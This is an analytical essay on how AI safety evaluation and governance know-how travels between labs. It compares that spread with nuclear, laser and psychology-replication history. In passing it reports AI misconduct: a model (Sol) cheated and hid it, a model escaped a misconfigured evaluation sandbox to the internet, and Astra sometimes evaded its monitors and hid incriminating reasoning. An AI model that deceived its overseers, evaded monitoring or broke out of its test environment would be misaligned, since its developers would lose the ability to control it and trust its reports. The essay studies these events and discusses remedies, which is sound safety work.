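Anthropic and Irregular were already working together closely when the fault occurred. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and it attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It says neither company knew about the misconfiguration, so their staff could have spent months in each other's offices without discovering it, unless someone had thought to test the connection.

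Working with the same expert also exposed rival companies to the same fault. The makers of the Rogowski electrodes had misled one of the laser builders in much the same way. An outside evaluator who spreads good practice among developers can also spread its own mistakes to all of them at once.

OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to discover its own. Two days later, Anthropic began a review that covered 141,006 evaluation runs, and it identified all three of its incidents the next day. The earliest had happened in April. According to Constantin, Irregular told the four developers about the problem in late July, but they told the public one at a time, with Google last. A lab that didn't use Irregular would have had to rely on these announcements. Anthropic's announcement on 30 July contained enough for any lab, including a Chinese one,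 to start checking its own test environments.

The transcripts would have been difficult to check by eye. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools also raise constant false alarms in a security test, because almost everything a model does there looks like an attack. Telling a real intrusion from a simulated one may well take experience, but checking before the test whether the machine can reach the internet does not. Anthropic lists this check among the precautions that could have prevented the incidents.

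The other proposed remedies also involve writing things down. The company Irregular plans to document the set-up and assumptions of each test with its customers. SC Media recommends keeping a record of every evaluation, so that a supplier that finds a fault months later can tell each customer whether the fault affected that customer's runs.

### From a score to a danger

Once a test has produced a score, somebody has to decide what it implies about the danger the test was meant to measure. A paper usually states the conclusion and a margin of error, but may say little about what else persuaded the authors. METR was fairly open about this. Because its three time-horizon estimates were unreliable, it relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that Sol was not far more capable than other leading models and would not fully automate AI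 research. A reader could not have reached that conclusion from the time-horizon estimates alone.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Sol cheated and sometimes hid its misconduct, but METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, since the company would then probably notice worse tendencies too. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A red team that finds nothing faces the same difficulty. METR thinks that an ordinary pre-release test can't resolve it, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Engineers from another lab could learn a good deal by watching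 METR weigh such evidence, but they would still need a developer willing to show them its records.

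## Safety governance and the judgement behind written rules

Once testers have estimated how dangerous a model is, someone has to decide what to do about it. Several developers publish their rules for this decision in safety frameworks, which a rival could easily copy. The rival might still decide differently in the same situation, because the rules leave a lot to the judgement of the people who apply them.

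### What the rules settle

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

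OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It can then order slower checks, such as red-teaming by experts. The scores inform the final decision but don't determine it, since OpenAI reserves the right to use "holistic judgment". The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more research.

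OpenAI's written framework makes clear who may stop a launch. An advisory group, appointed by the company's leadership to one-year terms, makes a recommendation. The chief executive or the chief executive's delegate makes the final decision, and the chief executive can also decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework.

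A new employee could learn all this in an hour, but not which worries her colleagues consider worth reporting or how strongly the group has to object before a chief executive postpones a launch.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI had to apply these rules to its GPT-6 Astra model in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had a few days of test results and expert opinions to go on.

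The framework allows the advisory group three conclusions, and "cannot rule out" is not one of them. Using that phrase let OpenAI take precautions before it had reached a conclusion. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions.

The choice of words mattered because, if a model is Critical in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes possible safeguards for High models but contains no Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

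On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI took these measures partly in response to the break-in at Hugging Face, so Astra's test results don't fully explain them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

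According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. It used the 2025 definition and did not mention a new version of the framework. OpenAI released the model two days after the declaration, having judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Somebody at OpenAI must therefore have decided that the new controls were good enough without a published standard to compare them with.

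### Did the evidence meet the threshold?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI warned that this score may be too high because Astra could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled.

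OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and well protected. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to give Astra any ideas. It broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

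Results from Irregular, the outside evaluator, were more mixed. On its test of finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

A strict reader could object that a browser and an operating system are only two hardened systems, not "many", and that Irregular's result is contrary evidence. A cautious reader might have declared the model Critical on 7 August. OpenAI's decision seems sensible, since wrongly calling Astra safe could do far more damage than wrongly calling it Critical. But the definition did not require this decision, and another competent team could have waited.

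### What an outsider can learn from the record

A lab in Shanghai could learn a good deal from these documents. It could copy the design of the expert tests and avoid relying on old flaws that a model may have memorized. It could also adopt a rule that OpenAI described in August for alarms about a likely breach of an important security boundary. If the staff on call can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. They still have to judge what counts as conclusive, but they can act without being sure of the danger.

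OpenAI has since automated more of this, using rules that people can learn without spending years in a company's culture. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes safeguards that the company published in November. Models train without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. For research work, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

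The documents reveal less about how OpenAI weighed the evidence. For a biology test about viruses that infect bacteria, the system card gives a provisional threshold of 9.40, where lower scores are better. OpenAI chose it using a statistical baseline, internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 13.13, so readers can see that it missed the threshold. The cybersecurity section gives no comparable number. It also doesn't say which result persuaded the company between 7 August and 1 September, or whether anyone objected.

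According to Astra's system card, the model is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, which the company relies on as a safeguard, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said it released Astra anyway because these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors, and because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests. The company did not say how much worse the findings would have had to be to stop the launch.

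At least part of this missing judgement should already exist in writing, rather than only as tacit knowledge. Under the framework, OpenAI has to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. An outsider would learn more from the minutes of the August meetings than from the public documents, and OpenAI could send the minutes without inviting anybody to its offices.

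### Similar rules in Shanghai

Companies openly borrow from each other's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced how it chooses which dangers to track. METR (2025) released a template into the public domain, with sample wording drawn mostly from the European Union's code of practice for AI. A company could fill it in and have a framework that looked much like everybody else's, but METR warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

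New laws also make the documents more alike. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements.

The nearest Chinese counterpart is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, first published in July 2025. Like OpenAI's framework, it has two levels. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and if it crosses a "red line", its developer should suspend development, release or both. Both frameworks cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, while the Shanghai laboratory tests models for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. The Chinese framework also addresses developers in general, so it can't determine who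 has the final say at any particular company.

These similarities suggest that the ideas have spread, though they don't show who took them from whom. There is also some evidence of practice. The Shanghai laboratory tested a range of models in 2025 and reported that none had crossed a red line. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, told AI2050, a research fellowship programme, that many groups in China are developing their own safety evaluations. Some of these test whether a model can lie to its users.

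This is evidence that Chinese researchers test models for danger. We can't infer from it whether a Chinese company would delay a model it wanted to sell, since the 2025 results gave nobody a reason to stop. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that companies' public statements about safety are hard to interpret without looking at the practices behind them. Better evidence would be a Chinese developer's record, similar to Astra's, of when staff became worried, which work they stopped and why they later resumed it.

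### Learning which warnings count

Governance is the area of AI safety most likely to involve collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by taking part in a group's life. Suppose a tester notices that a model has twice mentioned being monitored, for no obvious reason. She has to decide whether to tell her manager, write a formal report or carry on. If she reports every oddity, people may stop reading her reports. She learns what is worth reporting partly by seeing what happens to colleagues who speak up, and the standard may be different at another company.

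A list of reportable events would help, but it could not include kinds of behaviour that nobody had seen before. Good judgement about warnings is also hard to learn from experience. A laser builder knew at once whether his laser worked, but a company that ignores a serious warning will often suffer no consequences, and its staff may conclude that they were right to ignore it.

If people learn this sort of judgement from each other, outsiders who have worked elsewhere should be able to notice bad habits that the staff no longer see. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear power companies formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which organises peer reviews for this purpose. A team of experienced people from other operators spends two weeks or more at a plant, where they watch the staff at work, interview them and compare what they find with agreed standards. They report weaknesses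 privately to the plant's managers, and reviewers later check whether the plant has corrected them.

The reviewers can see things a safety manual doesn't contain, such as a technician hesitating to contradict a supervisor. They can also compare the plant with their own, which the staff being reviewed can't easily do. Civil operators have less to hide from each other than weapons laboratories do, so they can let visitors see a good deal.

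It is hard to tell how much safer the reviews make the plants. Ding told AI2050 that international industry associations of this kind work with very little transparency, which makes them difficult to study. Nearly every commercial operator also belongs to the nuclear association, so there is no good group of unreviewed plants for comparison. Reactors, training and regulation have also changed, and any of these could explain an improvement in safety.

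### China's record in nuclear power and aviation

Ding began his research because China often leads the world on measures of safety in nuclear power and civil aviation. This surprised him, since people usually associate safety in dangerous industries with a free press and democratic institutions. He recalled that when the US Federal Aviation Administration was helping India improve its aviation safety, it held up China as a model. China's record isn't perfect, however. A China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board.

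Ding says that international associations of companies did much of the important work in both industries. His early hypothesis is that these associations have a strong reason to help their weakest members, because one airline's crash damages every airline's reputation. If so, good safety practice can reach China through contact between companies, even without close relations between governments.

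But the contact may work through peer pressure rather than by passing on tacit knowledge. Ding emphasises that companies share their incidents and safety data with each other in private, where their peers can put pressure on them. The manager of a badly run plant may already know what is wrong with it but act only when he has to explain his poor ranking to people whose opinion he values.

Chinese aviation had a related problem, which was that people feared being punished if they reported incidents. American pilots and technicians can report mistakes with some protection from punishment, which has helped make flying safer. Based on his first interviews, Ding says that China instead increased the punishment for staying silent, and that its reporting became equally rigorous.

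This counts against the idea that a safety culture has to pass from person to person. A change in the penalties seems to have been enough to get people in China to report incidents, without copying American attitudes. That suggests many staff already knew what they ought to report. However, Ding's interviews were preliminary, and an accident that has already happened is easier to recognise than an early warning.

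### Knowing what to do and doing it

AI companies may also know what to do but lack a reason to do it, or the people who know may lack the authority to act. These explanations fit much of the evidence about governance at least as well as tacit knowledge does.

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, but not every test or training run in which a model could use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI therefore knew a fair amount about monitoring but had not applied it where it turned out to be needed. The company estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

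Cost may explain the gap, but OpenAI says it monitored the work it had considered most dangerous. If that is right, its staff misjudged where the danger lay, and more experienced colleagues might have corrected them. The public record fits both explanations. OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks of the incident, which suggests that it had mainly lacked a reason to act. But the extension also required a lot of new engineering and lessons from the attack itself, so OpenAI had probably lacked more than motivation.

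Competition gives every developer a reason to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to stay more careful than the rival. Even with these conditions, the clause shows that a company's idea of adequate safety can depend on what its competitors do.

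*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports OpenAI's argument that a lab which holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. OpenAI wants several labs to adopt the same rules, so that each knows what the others have to do. Such an agreement would need negotiation and a way to check compliance, but the labs' engineers would not necessarily have to watch each other work.

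Lack of authority is harder to see from outside. An advisory group that can't block a launch may give excellent advice that the chief executive ignores. OpenAI, however, did pause training in the summer of 2026 and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. Someone there evidently had the power to stop the work, but used it only after a public embarrassment had made continuing much less attractive.

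The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident shows that these explanations can be hard to separate even afterwards. In 2008, engineers at Tokyo Electric, which ran the plant, estimated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike it. The company's managers doubted the estimate, asked for further study and put off building defences, and a tsunami wrecked the plant in 2011. The managers may have failed to recognise a serious warning, or have found it too expensive to take seriously. Tokyo Electric belonged to the operators' association, but membership did not prevent either mistake.

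### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate the effects of knowledge and incentives by giving staff at several companies the same anonymous case file and asking them in private what they would do. The file would contain roughly what OpenAI knew about Astra on 7 August. Employers would not see the answers and would have no product to sell in the exercise. If staff at an isolated lab gave much the same answers as experienced teams, but their company regularly released models in similar circumstances, the problem would be incentives or authority. If they missed warnings that experienced teams agreed were serious, they would lack knowledge, though a good collection of past cases might supply it without a visit.

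The opposite experiment would change companies' incentives but not their contact with experienced labs, as a new law or a serious accident might. If companies with no links to those labs soon made better decisions, they probably already knew how. If they hired more staff and spent more money but still missed the same warnings, that would be much better evidence for tacit knowledge. Researchers would have to judge the companies by what they did, because a new law can improve documents very quickly.

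Internal records could show more directly whether a company lacked knowledge or failed to use it. An investigator could look for warnings that staff raised before an incident and find out what happened to them. Accurate warnings that managers overruled would mean that the company had the knowledge and didn't use it. An empty file would be harder to interpret, because the staff might have missed the problem or been afraid to write it down. Anonymous interviews could help distinguish ignorance from fear. Fear was the obstacle in Chinese aviation, and a visit from foreign experts would not have removed it.

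## Other ways for know-how to travel

A lab whose testers miss planted flaws that other teams find has alternatives to visiting a rival. It can read fuller reports, run other people's software, hire an experienced tester, bring in an outside evaluator, work out the answer alone or give the job to an AI agent. The fourth premise of the case for contact is that none of these is an adequate substitute. That premise is false if the lab can get each missing piece of know-how in at least one of these ways, quickly enough to matter.

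### Reporting how hard it was

In his study of sapphire, Collins proposed that experimenters report how hard a result was to get and how hard it still is. He called this a "second order measure of skill", because readers learn how much skill a task takes without learning the skill itself. In his sample wording, the experimenters needed 17 months and around 165 runs of about a day each to get their first result. They now succeed with most new samples in around seven two-hour runs (range 1 to 13), and they include a diagram of their last ten samples.

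A reader who knows about the 165 runs is unlikely to give up after twenty. The later figure is useful too, because someone who still needs a hundred runs after a year of practice has probably missed something. Collins compared this to learning to ride a bicycle. Anyone who believed learning took one minute would fall off for a few minutes and then doubt that bicycles could be ridden. Other skills, such as golf, stay difficult after the first success, and newcomers need to know which kind of skill they are learning.

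A statement of this kind for a safety evaluation might read as follows. The figures are invented.

> Three of us took eleven weeks to get a model to complete this task for the first time. We tried about 240 combinations of instructions, tools and time limits, and a fault in our harness spoiled roughly the first 60. On a new model we now need about 40 attempts of 20 minutes each. The number of attempts ranged from 6 to 110 over the last eight models. A colleague who had only our written notes needed 130 attempts on her first model. We stop if a model has not completed the task after 200 attempts.

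Suppose another lab tests one of the same models, which has open weights, and fails 120 times. If each attempt by the original team had a 1 in 40 chance of success, an equally skilled team would fail 120 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the lab should suspect its own technique. The same failures with a different model would be harder to interpret, because that model may lack the ability.

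The sentence about the colleague goes beyond what Collins proposed. It gives a rough idea of what the notes leave out, though she may have needed 130 attempts just because she was new. A company could find out whether that was the reason, without involving a rival, by giving some new employees only the notes and letting others sit with the team. This would also test whether better writing can replace contact.

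Authors may worry that such admissions make them look weak, but much of the embarrassment would disappear if a conference or regulator required them from everyone. AI companies have another reason for caution when the task is an attack on a released model, because a criminal who learns that success takes forty attempts would know to keep trying after ten failures. The companies could share those figures privately.

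A few lines of this sort would teach readers some of the patience that the Glasgow group learned from its Russian visitor. They would not build trust as easily, and a number in a stranger's paper may not be enough to persuade a team to keep trying for eleven weeks.

### Advice from the original authors

Readers who get stuck can also write to the authors. Psychologists have tested how much this helps, with far more people than any study of laser builders could include. The question arose because a project published in 2015 repeated about a hundred psychology studies and, by its main criterion, confirmed only 36 of 97 findings. Many of the original findings might have been wrong, or the researchers repeating the studies might have lacked the skill.

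Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) tried to separate these explanations in *Many Labs 4*. They wanted a finding that was probably real but needed know-how that only experts might have. They chose a 1994 experiment on mortality salience, the idea that reminders of death make people defend their view of the world. In it, American participants who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one.

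Twenty-one American labs ran the experiment, with more than 2,200 participants in total. About half the labs, chosen at random, designed their own version from the published method and were not allowed to ask experts for help. The others followed a common procedure that included advice and informal tips from several of the original researchers. Neither group reproduced the effect.

The overall difference between people who thought about death and those who didn't was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues recount in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* that critics accused the project of departing from its own plan, and found an effect when they counted only labs with at least 40 participants in each condition. Hoogeveen and colleagues then tried 45 combinations of rules about which labs and participants to include,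 and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect.

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) revisited ten replications from the 2015 project whose designs the original researchers had objected to before data collection. Only one of the ten had given a statistically significant result. The *Many Labs 5* team revised the designs and put them through formal peer review by experts. Several labs then ran the old and revised designs for each finding, with a median of about 1,280 participants per finding.

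| Version of the experiment | Median effect size (r) |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| Replications in the 2015 project | 0.11 |
| The 2015 designs, run again | 0.04 |
| Designs revised after expert review | 0.05 |

The effect is measured as a correlation, r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The revised designs increased it by only 0.002 in one main analysis and 0.014 in the other.

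Expert help can't improve a replication if the effect isn't real, so these results don't show that such help is useless. If an effect has true size T and a team is skilled enough to detect a share s of it, the team will measure about s × T. Expert advice that raises s from s₁ to s₂ increases the measured effect by (s₂ − s₁) × T, which is zero whenever T is zero, however good the advice was. Klein and colleagues called this "the worst possible outcome" for their original question. The project's final paper, as quoted by FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*, described the results as "non-diagnostic".

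Hans IJzerman, who worked on the later project, made a similar point in the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due* (2020). He noted that nine of the ten studies the project chose had already failed to replicate, so perhaps no advice could have made them replicate. He wanted someone to repeat the test with findings known to be real but difficult to reproduce.

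Even so, the ten studies are evidence against blaming the designs. If the true effects were as large as the original ones, the old designs captured roughly 11% of their size (0.04 ÷ 0.37) and the revised designs about 14%. Either most of the effects were much smaller than reported, or the experts' advice did very little to recover them.

Neither project tested the kind of contact that laser builders had. The psychologists got comments on their plans, and in the earlier project they had many exchanges with the authors, but they didn't work beside someone for whom the experiment had succeeded. A fair test of such contact would need a real effect. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, 2025) describes one from the same theory as the 1994 experiment. Researchers in 22 labs in 11 countries, with 3,447 participants, confirmed that they could prompt thoughts of death and that the effect was stronger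 when they measured it without a delay.

AI researchers could run a better test than either project, because they can deliberately plant a flaw in a model and be certain it is there. They could randomly assign teams to receive only the published method, the method and phone access to its authors, or a week with an experienced team. If the visits raised the share of flaws found from half to three quarters, about 58 independent investigations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would be expensive, but much cheaper than a permanent exchange programme that didn't work.

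### What shared software settles

A lab can avoid many misunderstandings about an evaluation by running the original code. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for this purpose. An Inspect evaluation has a dataset of problems, a "solver" that determines how the model tackles them, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. The solver can be a single prompt or an agent with tools that works through many steps. Inspect also logs the settings and everything the model did.

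If two labs run the same version of an evaluation with the same model and settings, they follow the same procedure. Doing so would have prevented the mistake that lowered the Singapore institute's score on a maths test by several points, because the length limit and the rule for extracting answers would have come with the code. The scores may still differ a little, since models answer partly at random.

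The user still has to decide whether the problems represent a danger worth measuring, choose limits for a new model, write instructions that bring out its abilities, and check whether the machine it runs on can reach the internet. Inspect makes the transcripts easy to read, but the user may not read them. A team with little experience could download an excellent evaluation, get a score of zero and wrongly report that the model is safe.

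Nuclear weapons designers have relied on shared software for much longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied how these weapons developed and spread, drawing partly on designers' recollections. Designers at the American laboratories use programs of 100,000 to a million lines to predict how a weapon will behave. Some of them estimate, in the reprint of the study in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), that these programs explain at best 95% of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only half. They counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it, and occasionally a program gave the right answer and they didn't know why.

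The designers insisted that the software still required human judgement. Their jobs gave them an interest in saying so, but the mismatch between predictions and test results supports them. Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, though many more people could presumably have run the programs.

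Software should convey more know-how in AI testing than in weapons design. A weapons designer could fully check a program only by setting off a bomb, but an AI tester can change one line and rerun the evaluation the same afternoon. A beginner using Inspect can therefore make many mistakes quickly and learn from them, if she has some way to recognize them.

### Hiring someone who knows

When an experienced tester changes jobs, she takes her judgement with her, even if the two employers never speak. Four of the twelve links in the laser network were similar long stays, and a Glasgow physicist took the sapphire technique to Stanford. Governments have worried that weapons knowledge could spread the same way. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* considers whether countries that wanted nuclear weapons had recruited unemployed scientists from the former Soviet programme.

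One person can bring a group know-how it lacks. The physicists at Los Alamos, who designed the first atomic bomb, struggled with the fluid dynamics of one design because their work was too formal and mathematical. The British delegation included Geoffrey Taylor, who had immense experience of the subject. MacKenzie quotes a report that most of the "simple intuitive considerations" behind the physicists' understanding came from discussions with him. Taylor seems to have given some of the world's best physicists know-how that they had not managed to get from equations.

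But Britain's atomic bomb shows the limits of this route. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb before Britain tried to copy it. Mackenzie and Spinardi note that the copy took longer than the original and had a significantly different design. Los Alamos had thousands of staff with narrow tasks, so the few people who came home could have known only part of what the staff knew collectively. Britain also had less money, which may explain some of the delay.

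A red team is much smaller than a weapons laboratory, so one experienced recruit could bring much of her old team's skill with her. She would have more trouble bringing her old company's safety culture. If her old colleagues delayed a launch whenever two testers were worried, and her new colleagues don't, she may stop raising concerns before they change their habits.

Contracts also affect what know-how moves with people. A tester who leaves a lab usually has to leave her transcripts, code and internal manuals behind, but she keeps her sense of when a model is about to stop refusing. Her new employer therefore gets the tacit part of her know-how more easily than the part she could have written down. For a lab in Beijing that wants to learn from labs in San Francisco, finding someone able and willing to move may be a bigger obstacle than contracts.

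### Evaluators who work with everyone

An outside evaluator can work with several labs without any of them having to admit a competitor. Ten labs would need 45 relationships to learn directly from each other, but only ten to learn through a single evaluator. This also suits companies that guard their know-how, because an evaluator can promise each one not to repeat its secrets and still get better at testing with every model she examines. Some of the largest American companies have recently gone further and promised to host embedded evaluators.

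To pass on know-how, an evaluator has to do the testing herself. In Collins's laser study, people who passed on information about the device without having built one failed to teach anyone, although Collins had few cases. A standards body whose staff only read reports might fail in the same way. Someone who has spent months probing models from five companies is more like the physicist who took the technique to Stanford.

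A consultant who tests models for competing AI companies has to distinguish her own skill from her clients' secrets. If one company shows her an unpublished attack, she can't use it on a competitor's model without permission. But she may still look for similar weaknesses, perhaps without remembering where the idea came from. Companies worried about this can restrict what she sees, but she will then learn less that is useful to anyone.

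Several of Irregular's customers inherited the same fault. Labs can reduce this risk by using at least two evaluators who don't share their test environments. They would lose some of the simplicity that made a go-between attractive, but they might notice when one evaluator had spread a mistake to everyone.

### Working it out alone

A lab with none of these sources can try to reinvent the practice. Nuclear weapons are a useful case because several countries knew that a bomb was possible and had read a lot about how it worked.

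By April 1943, physicists understood the basic idea of an atomic bomb well enough to explain it to the first recruits at Los Alamos in five lectures. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a friend that once the laboratory had enough plutonium, the rest would be "easy and obvious". An early plan provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. MacKenzie attributes part of this growth to a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from practical problems that the physicists had thought were simple. For example, they had expected to buy a suitable gun from the military for the simplest bomb design, but had to design most of it themselves.

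In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the atomic bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it, with some of the best physicists in Europe and Stalin's full support. Mackenzie and Spinardi calculate that the copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. The designers had to develop many of the technological skills again.

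The stolen description may still have saved time. The war had devastated the country, and producing plutonium there required an enormous effort, so the work might have taken longer without the description. Nobody can say how much of the four years was spent learning skills the document left out, but the comparison does show that a detailed plan doesn't necessarily make copying quick.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who later wanted the weapons would have to reinvent them in part, although people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. The same may be true of safety practice. Any competent lab can quickly try well-known attacks on its model and catch the obvious failures, but finding a failure that appears once in several thousand attempts may take years of experience.

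Reinvention should require fewer resources in AI than in weapons design, because a failed test takes minutes of computing. But failures can be harder to notice. Builders know something is wrong when a bomb fizzles or a laser is dead, whereas an inadequate safety test produces a reassuring result, so the lab that most needs to improve its methods may see no reason to. Planted flaws would help here as well, since they give an isolated team the failures it needs to learn from.

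If open-weight models trail the leading ones by less than a year, a lab that takes four years rather than four months to reinvent a method will miss several generations of models. Researchers could measure how long reinvention takes by asking teams when they first suspected a problem, when they solved it and whether they had seen somebody else's solution. Their answers would be better evidence of how much labs need contact than the history of any weapon.

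### Can an AI agent carry the skill?

A lab might not need to learn a skill if it could run a program with that skill. An agent that tests models well could reach hundreds of labs as quickly as they could download it, and they could use it without understanding how it works.

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post, describes a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND in which Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological weapons. They break the knowledge into separate abilities and argue that an AI model can put guidance on each of them into words. They also discuss the terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but built a bomb using sources he found online and solved unexpected problems as they arose.

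If they are right, models could also explain safety testing to beginners. But they based their claim partly on conversations with models from late 2024. A beginner who gets good advice from a model may still fail at the laboratory bench, because they may not notice the detail that matters and so never ask about it. This problem, called mismatched salience, can arise with human advisers too.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in 2026, gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. The share who completed the core tasks did not differ significantly between the groups (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without), although the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

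More than nine in ten people in both groups failed to finish, as someone who believes in tacit knowledge would expect. However, the trial had no group with a hands-on teacher, so it can't show that people failed for lack of personal contact. A teacher might have raised the success rate to 60%, or the tasks might have been too long for any beginner in the time allowed. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at explaining what to do.

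An agent that does the work itself avoids the problem of teaching a person. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures, cases where a model behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. This is promising evidence that labs could share, as software, part of the skill of fixing models. A month earlier, Kirgis and colleagues had reported a less encouraging result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Their agents worked on research questions from two unpublished papers and did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

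The two studies set different kinds of tasks. An agent asked to reduce a known failure starts with a problem someone has already identified. An agent given an open research question must also choose what to measure and judge whether its evidence supports the conclusion. Red-teamers and evaluators face the same choices and judgments, and papers and software convey these parts of their work least well.

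Neither study settles how much agents can do. Two rejected results are a small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach, though they also knew the subject better than most judges would. Ten mitigated failures are more encouraging, but a lab would want to know whether the methods also work on failures the researchers did not choose. Agents are improving quickly, so either result could soon be out of date.

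A lab that relies on an agent also needs to know whether the agent is any good. It could test the agent with planted flaws, as it would test a human team, but it would still need people who could recognise when a plausible report is wrong.

An AI agent trained on published papers starts with much the same gaps in know-how as a human reader, though it can fill some of them by experiment. A company could also train an agent on its testers' full transcripts, including failed attacks and arguments over borderline answers. The agent might then pick up habits that the testers couldn't describe. But a company that won't share those transcripts with its rivals has the same reasons not to share the agent.

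## Sharing nuclear safety technology between rivals

A company that keeps its testers' transcripts from a competitor is protecting its products. Nuclear weapons laboratories have far more to protect, yet the United States has sometimes wanted a rival to have better safety technology, because a Soviet missile launched by a rogue officer would have done as much damage as one launched on orders from Moscow.

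*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, proposes a theory of when rivals succeed in sharing nuclear safety technology. They can share a simple safety device by describing what it does, because the other side's engineers can then build their own. Sharing a complex device takes regular contact between the two sides' engineers, who have to convey tacit knowledge and build enough trust to discuss the device without either side fearing for its other secrets.

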